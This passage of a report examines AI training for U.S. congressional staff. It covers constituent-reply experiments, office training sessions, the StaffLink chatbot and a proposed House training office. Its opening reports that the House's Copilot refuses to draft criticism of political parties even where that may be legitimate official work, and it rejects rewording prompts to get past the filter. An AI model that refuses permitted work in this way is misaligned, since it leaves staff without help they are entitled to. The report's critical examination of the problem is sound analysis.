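Copilot can also fail to help because the House's version is designed to refuse political requests. One aide showed The Washington Post a response that began, "I can't create content that criticizes or condemns political parties", and then ruled out posts attacking either party.

The filter may prevent some misuse. House ethics rules forbid using official resources for campaigning, and an aide who asks Copilot for an attack on an opponent may be close to breaking them. But criticism is also part of official work. A Member may want to explain why the other party's budget would hurt the district, and a press secretary would reasonably expect help with the draft. It is not publicly known how often Copilot refuses such requests, or whether it would also refuse to write a sharp question for an agency head at an oversight hearing.

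The Foundation's usual advice to rephrase a prompt is less suitable here, because rewording a request until it passes the filter defeats the filter's purpose. An aide could ask Copilot for the facts, such as what the budget cuts and when, and write the criticism themselves. House staff can also use the other approved chatbots, if their office allows it. The aide should not assume that an answer is fair because Copilot provided it.

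### How constituents judge AI-drafted replies

Constituents are more likely to read replies to their own letters than Dear Colleague letters or hearing memos. Fu, Newman and colleagues (2023) ran the most detailed experiment on such replies, reported in *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication*. They recruited 120 Americans interested in politics to play legislative staff and answer three letters each, on subjects such as health insurance and climate change. A third had no AI help, a third could request single sentences, and a third could request a full draft. The suggestions came from GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT.

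People with full drafts finished all three replies in 8.5 minutes on average, compared with 16.4 minutes for those without help. Sentence suggestions saved no significant time. The full drafts supplied about 76% of the words in the final replies, and writers accepted the draft unchanged in 31 of 120 cases.

The researchers then asked 1,000 other people whether the replies were "helpful and reasonable" and converted their answers to a scale from 0 to 1. Half of these readers saw a label on the AI-assisted replies disclosing that AI had generated parts of them.

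| Reply | Score without label | Score with label |
|---|---|---|
| Generic automatic reply from a legislator's office | 0.24 | – |
| Written by a person without AI | 0.57 | – |
| Written by GPT-3 and not edited | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Drafted by GPT-3 and edited by a person | 0.69 | 0.65 |

The edited drafts beat the replies that people had written alone, even with the label. But the writers were not congressional aides and had no Member's positions to represent, so an experienced correspondent might well have done better. The comparison with generic replies may be more relevant to a busy office, because busy offices often send them.

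The label's effect is less certain. For edited drafts, the fall from 0.69 to 0.65 was not statistically significant. For unedited drafts, Fu and colleagues report a p-value of 0.07, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold, but their test statistic of 2.67 would normally give a p-value of about 0.008. If the reported p-value is a misprint, disclosure had a statistically significant negative effect on unedited replies.

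Sarah Kreps and Maurice Jakesch, two of the same researchers, also studied trust in two experiments, which the GovLab's *Conversing with Congress* (2023) describes. In the first, each participant read four replies and rated the legislator's trustworthiness. Generic replies scored poorly, while AI-assisted ones raised trust, particularly when a person had been involved. The second compared relevant AI replies with irrelevant ones, because models made more mistakes at the time.

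The first experiment's design closely matches the reader survey by Fu and colleagues, including the mix of replies each person saw. The two papers may draw on the same readers, so they should not count as independent confirmation. Neither asked readers to check whether a reply was correct, and a constituent would probably have found ChatGPT's account of the veterans' appeals process helpful and reasonable too.

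A newer experiment tested disclosure in other kinds of writing. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and Matulic, 2025) draws on 990 evaluations from 261 people across six kinds of message. Learning that AI had been involved generally made readers see the writer as less trustworthy, caring, competent and likeable. The drop was largest for social and personal messages, and smaller among readers who knew more about AI.

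The Foundation's template and its two 2024 guides do not ask offices to tell constituents when AI has helped with a reply. According to Stanford HAI's summary of her talk, Kreps favours disclosure and having a person who is accountable for the text. An office might reasonably worry that disclosing AI use would reduce trust, but constituents may react worse if they discover it themselves, which the experiments did not test. The risk seems greatest in casework, because someone who has written about an operation they cannot afford is likely to care who wrote the reply. The caseworker could at least write the paragraph about the operation without AI.

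## Training for staff and how they received it

POPVOX Foundation publishes written guides and also teaches congressional staff directly, through webinars, self-led exercises, a newsletter and visits to individual offices. It does this because the guides help only the staff who find and read them, and those staff must still work out how the advice applies to their own jobs.

One of the first lessons was a webinar with the R Street Institute, a think tank where Wilson once worked. The invitation, R Street Institute's *A Legislative Staffer's Beginner's Guide to AI*, gives the date as shortly before Thanksgiving but omits the year. It was almost certainly 2023, because Wilson joined the Foundation that year and the invitation was online by May 2024. The webinar was to cover the House's approved tools, good practice for legislative teams and examples of use, including drafting replies to constituents'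 mail, which was ambitious under the House rules of the time.

The February 2024 prompt sheet by the Foundation for American Innovation and POPVOX Foundation let staff work through exercises at their own pace. POPVOX Foundation used the self-led format again for its AI Summer Camp in August 2025, a month when Congress is usually in recess. The format suits aides with unpredictable schedules, but nobody points out their mistakes. The sheet's sample answers contain invented provisions that a beginner could easily miss.

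The newsletter, Keeping Pace, is better suited to a subject that changes every month. It replaced Future-Proofing Congress in 2026 and combines AI news with prompting tips and examples from congressional offices. An issue takes about eight minutes to read. Wilson's first letter to readers lists three products that Anthropic announced within ten days in April, followed by new models from OpenAI and DeepSeek. She promises "no vendor bias, no asks, no politics", which is slightly too strong, since the same issue recommends a podcast in which she argues for a new House training office.

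### An office session from start to finish

Wilson now prefers to teach one office at a time. By April 2025 she had helped train dozens of offices, according to the Washington Examiner. She described a typical session to Tews in June 2026.

A chief of staff invites the Foundation to train the Washington team around a conference table, sometimes with colleagues from the district. Wilson begins with the chamber's approved tools and guardrails, then the office's own policy. If the office has no policy, the chief of staff can use the meeting to discuss one. Wilson then explains what an LLM is and how to write a good prompt, because many aides have never logged in to ChatGPT. Finally, she opens the approved models and shows how their answers differ.

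This order makes sense because staff learn what they may not enter before they start typing. The live comparison is also useful because a fluent answer can seem authoritative until a second chatbot contradicts it, although two chatbots can make the same mistake.

Wilson objects to large briefings mainly because people don't ask their real questions there. A staff assistant may wonder whether AI could take over a tedious daily task but not want to ask in front of a crowd. Wilson also thinks many aides have fallen behind because they never have a free hour, and a meeting arranged by their boss gives them one.

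Staff can also be reluctant to speak in a small meeting. An aide who has been pasting constituents' letters into a personal account is unlikely to admit it with the chief of staff present. Wilson could set aside a few minutes for questions after the managers have left.

The larger difficulty is reaching enough offices. The House has 441 Members, counting non-voting delegates, and the Senate has 100, so even several dozen sessions would reach only a small share of offices. Offices also lose trained aides and hire new ones. A webinar reaches more people for the same effort, which is a good reason to keep offering webinars alongside the sessions.

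### Training from Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft's training for the House presumably focuses on Copilot. An aide who attends no other training may never learn when Claude or Gemini would do a job better.

OpenAI also writes lessons for congressional staff. Its *Here Comes August* (2026) offers sample prompts for planning a Member's summer recess. For one prompt, staff upload the Member's August schedules from the past three years and ask ChatGPT for four weeks of new events. Another prompt is for six events on affordable housing and education, with locations, banner themes and local speakers.

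The advice is practical, and OpenAI timed it for a task many offices were about to face. But it doesn't mention the chambers' rules or office policies, or suggest removing anything from the schedules first. An internal schedule can contain constituents' names, private telephone numbers, travel plans and security arrangements, so an aide who followed the instructions literally could break the rules of either chamber. A list of past public events would provide most of the information required for the task.

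The Foundation's February 2024 sheet, by contrast, puts the rule against entering non-public information first. OpenAI's omission may have had little effect, since its website showed only four views for the post, although that count may cover just one of several copies.

### StaffLink

StaffLink, the chatbot that the Foundation submitted to the House's reviewers, is also a teaching tool meant for interns, schedulers, press assistants and other junior staff. It answers questions using a fixed set of documents, including guides to junior jobs and advice on housing, congressional ethics and salary negotiations. The Foundation presents it partly as a proof of concept that gives staff hands-on experience with AI.

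StaffLink uses retrieval-augmented generation. When an aide asks a question, the system searches the documents for relevant passages and passes them to an OpenAI model, which uses them to write an answer. The Foundation says it keeps the model's "creativity" setting low so that the model draws only on the documents.

That overstates what the setting can do. Such settings normally control how much a model varies its wording, not where its information comes from. Retrieval does make a model less likely to make things up, but the search can miss the right passage, the model can misread it, or the guide can be out of date. A new aide asking about the rules on gifts should still check the answer with the ethics committee.

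The idea grew out of a 2023 student project, according to the Burnes Center's *Civic Connect*. The students worked with the Foundation and Representative Seth Moulton to test whether a chatbot could help answer constituents' questions. Two of them later joined POPVOX. Answering staff questions instead carried less risk, because an intern who gets a doubtful answer can ask a colleague.

Wilson told a House subcommittee in December 2025 that StaffLink had waited ten months for a decision and that Members who had submitted other tools reported similar delays. The director of House Digital Services also testified at the hearing. The Committee on House Administration's *Top takeaways from subcommittee hearing on future of constituent engagement* (2025) records that the subcommittee's chair, Stephanie Bice, asked how to build a chatbot that would give accurate responses. Having the chatbot answer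 from a fixed set of documents would partly address this.

No later decision is publicly known. The Civic Tech Field Guide's *StaffLink* entry, last modified in March 2026, still described the tool as experimental and active. Wilson did not include StaffLink when she listed the House's approved tools for Tews that June.

StaffLink seems a good candidate for quick review because it has a narrow purpose and does not need access to an office's files. But an aide may reveal something sensitive when asking about an ethics problem or a pay dispute, and StaffLink sends questions to OpenAI's model and displays the most common ones on a public page. The House could reasonably want to know what OpenAI keeps and how the Foundation screens that page, though answering those questions does not seem to require ten months.

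### What staff thought of the training

There is little evidence on whether the Foundation's training works. No attendance figures, participant surveys or evaluations appear to be public, so the main source is Wilson.

She told House appropriators that staff in every session felt behind, overwhelmed about how to start, and unsure of the rules. Her account describes how staff felt when they came for help, so it is good evidence of demand but doesn't show whether they left with a better understanding. It also comes from offices that chose to invite her. Members who ban AI probably invite her less often, and their staff may be more confused or may have no need to know.

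Wilson described more varied reactions elsewhere. She told Tews that some trainees were already comfortable with AI, while others had never tried it and worried about hallucinations. She also said she had noticed more curiosity in 2026. On a podcast from Highway to Hill, she warned of "shadow AI users" who don't know the rules.

The Foundation could easily learn more by asking trainees, before a session and again a month later, whether they may paste a constituent's letter into Copilot or an unpublished bill into ChatGPT. If more of them answered correctly the second time, that would be better evidence that the training worked than the number of invitations.

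### How staff use AI

More evidence exists on adoption, but adoption is a weak measure of the training. Staff may start using a chatbot because a colleague recommends it, and a well-trained aide may decide to use one less often.

The early figures come from small and unrepresentative groups. In FedScoop's early 2024 survey of the AI caucuses, seven offices said their staff used generative AI and five said theirs did not. In April 2025, Colin Raby, a former AI specialist for Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, told the Washington Examiner that about two-thirds of the staff he had worked with used ChatGPT daily, though none had an account when he arrived. Krishnamoorthi's office was unusual in having hired an AI specialist.

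The Washington Post interviewed more people in August 2026 and found broad use of AI, often by staff who did not know the rules. A former senior Republican aide said his office had subscribed to both ChatGPT and Claude and let staff use them as they liked. A press secretary in a stricter office complained that offices with looser rules had an unfair advantage because they could produce more opinion articles.

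No discipline is known, but some may have occurred, since the CAO's office would not comment on enforcement and the Senate Sergeant at Arms did not respond. Even so, penalties are unlikely to deter people who haven't heard of them. The House's count of Copilot licences in use is more precise, but it covers only one tool and does not show how often people open it.

The broadest measurement of AI use in Congress comes from Nicholas Decker's *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, a blog post he describes as a first pass at a paper. Decker ran the Congressional Record and the text of every bill from the two most recent Congresses through Pangram, commercial software that estimates whether AI wrote a text. In the latest three months he examined, Pangram classified 25% of the documents in the Record as AI-generated.

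Most of that text was ceremonial. Pangram classified as largely AI-written 26% of "extensions of remarks", the written tributes and commentary that Members add to the Record, but only about 3% of floor speeches. Counting partial help from AI nearly doubled the apparent use in speeches. Use was higher in the House than in the Senate, even after Decker accounted for the House's larger number of written remarks and younger Members.

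Decker also had Claude rate the texts on five scales, including economic and social ideology. AI-written text was more socially progressive within both parties, by about 30% of the gap between them. He did not find the same shift in substantive bills, and he suspects the shift reflects the chatbots' style and the kinds of text that staff choose to write with them. Members who used AI did not introduce more bills once he accounted for their earlier productivity.

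The findings depend heavily on Pangram, an AI detector that its maker let Decker use for free. Tributes follow set formulas, so the detector might mistake some of them for AI writing. Texts from before ChatGPT's release would help measure such errors, but Decker's collection begins in January 2023, a few weeks after the release. The early months may still serve as a rough baseline, since few offices were using ChatGPT then. The method also misses memos, research and casework, where AI use may be more common.

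After discovering an error in his analysis, Decker withdrew his original finding that aides carried their use of AI from office to office, although the post's introduction still includes it. The finding would have meant that training one person could eventually influence several offices.

POPVOX Foundation replied in the comments, calling the study "fantastic work" and suggesting that differences in adoption probably reflect which tools each chamber has approved. This might help explain the gap between the House and Senate, but not differences between two House offices with the same approved tools. It also noted that Copilot's filter sometimes blocks political text, which might contribute to the difference between speeches and tributes, though staff can turn to other chatbots.

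In its third and most persuasive point, the Foundation objected to using the number of bills as a measure of productivity, because AI could affect oversight, the quality of legislation or casework without changing that number. For example, AI could help an aide answer constituents' letters faster without leading the Member to introduce more bills.

The comment ends with an offer to exchange information. If the Foundation shared the dates of its office sessions, Decker could check whether AI-written text became more or less common afterwards. This would be the first public test of whether the sessions have any effect, but it would not show whether staff were using AI more safely, and offices that request training may already be planning to use it more.

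### The proposed training office

The $1 million House training office that Wilson requested in March 2026 would be called the Congressional Capacity and Technology Office, or C-TECH. Its first six staff would serve committees as well as Members and contact offices that had not asked for help. She modelled it on the House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, another independent office that the House created to fill a specific gap.

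Wilson argues that the House has spent money on AI without giving Members and staff confidence in using it. The unused Copilot licences are consistent with this, although they may have other causes. She also criticised the Library of Congress's request for a $5.4 million AI platform for the Congressional Research Service, which writes reports for Members. The Library's acting head had said that the service could not tolerate a single hallucination. Wilson replied that no AI system could meet that standard, and that a platform without support for its users would waste money. The Library's caution is reasonable for reports that Members rely on, but the platform would not help if staff were afraid to use it.

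The House could instead give staff and money to the CAO's existing AI Center of Excellence, which might be quicker than setting up a new office. But the CAO's office handles enforcement, and an aide who has made a mistake may be more willing to ask for advice from an independent office that cannot take away access to the tools.

Six staff could plausibly cover the House. Visiting each Member's office once a year would mean about 74 visits per person, or one or two a week, not counting committees and follow-up questions. The budget works out to roughly $167,000 per person for all costs, so little would be left after pay.

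C-TECH competed with many other requests. The American Governance Institute's *Legislative branch appropriations documents* lists 19 entries for public witnesses that year, including two more from POPVOX Foundation. Danielle Stewart requested $10 million for the House's modernisation account, among other things, and Anne Meeker requested a casework liaison office within the CAO. Wilson also requested $650,000 for support agencies to test AI tools and $500,000 to speed up the CAO's technology reviews.

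The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill 34 to 28 on 20 May. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* (2026) describes 18 amendments, none of which concerned C-TECH, and records no vote by the full House as of 30 July. The House does not appear to have created the office since. Cost alone would be a weak reason to refuse it, because $1 million is about 0.05% of the $2.1 billion that the bill gives the House, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Legislative Branch Summary*.

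Will (2026), in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*, reported on a different proposal that appeared in late October, a bill to create a Congressional Office of Technology. The office would succeed the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress stopped funding in the 1990s. Scientists and engineers on leave from universities or industry could serve there for up to a year, advising Congress on subjects such as AI, fusion and biotechnology rather than teaching aides to use Copilot. The office would have to answer questions within two weeks. The bill specifies no funding, though supporters of the idea most recently asked for $6 million. Similar bills failed in earlier Congresses.
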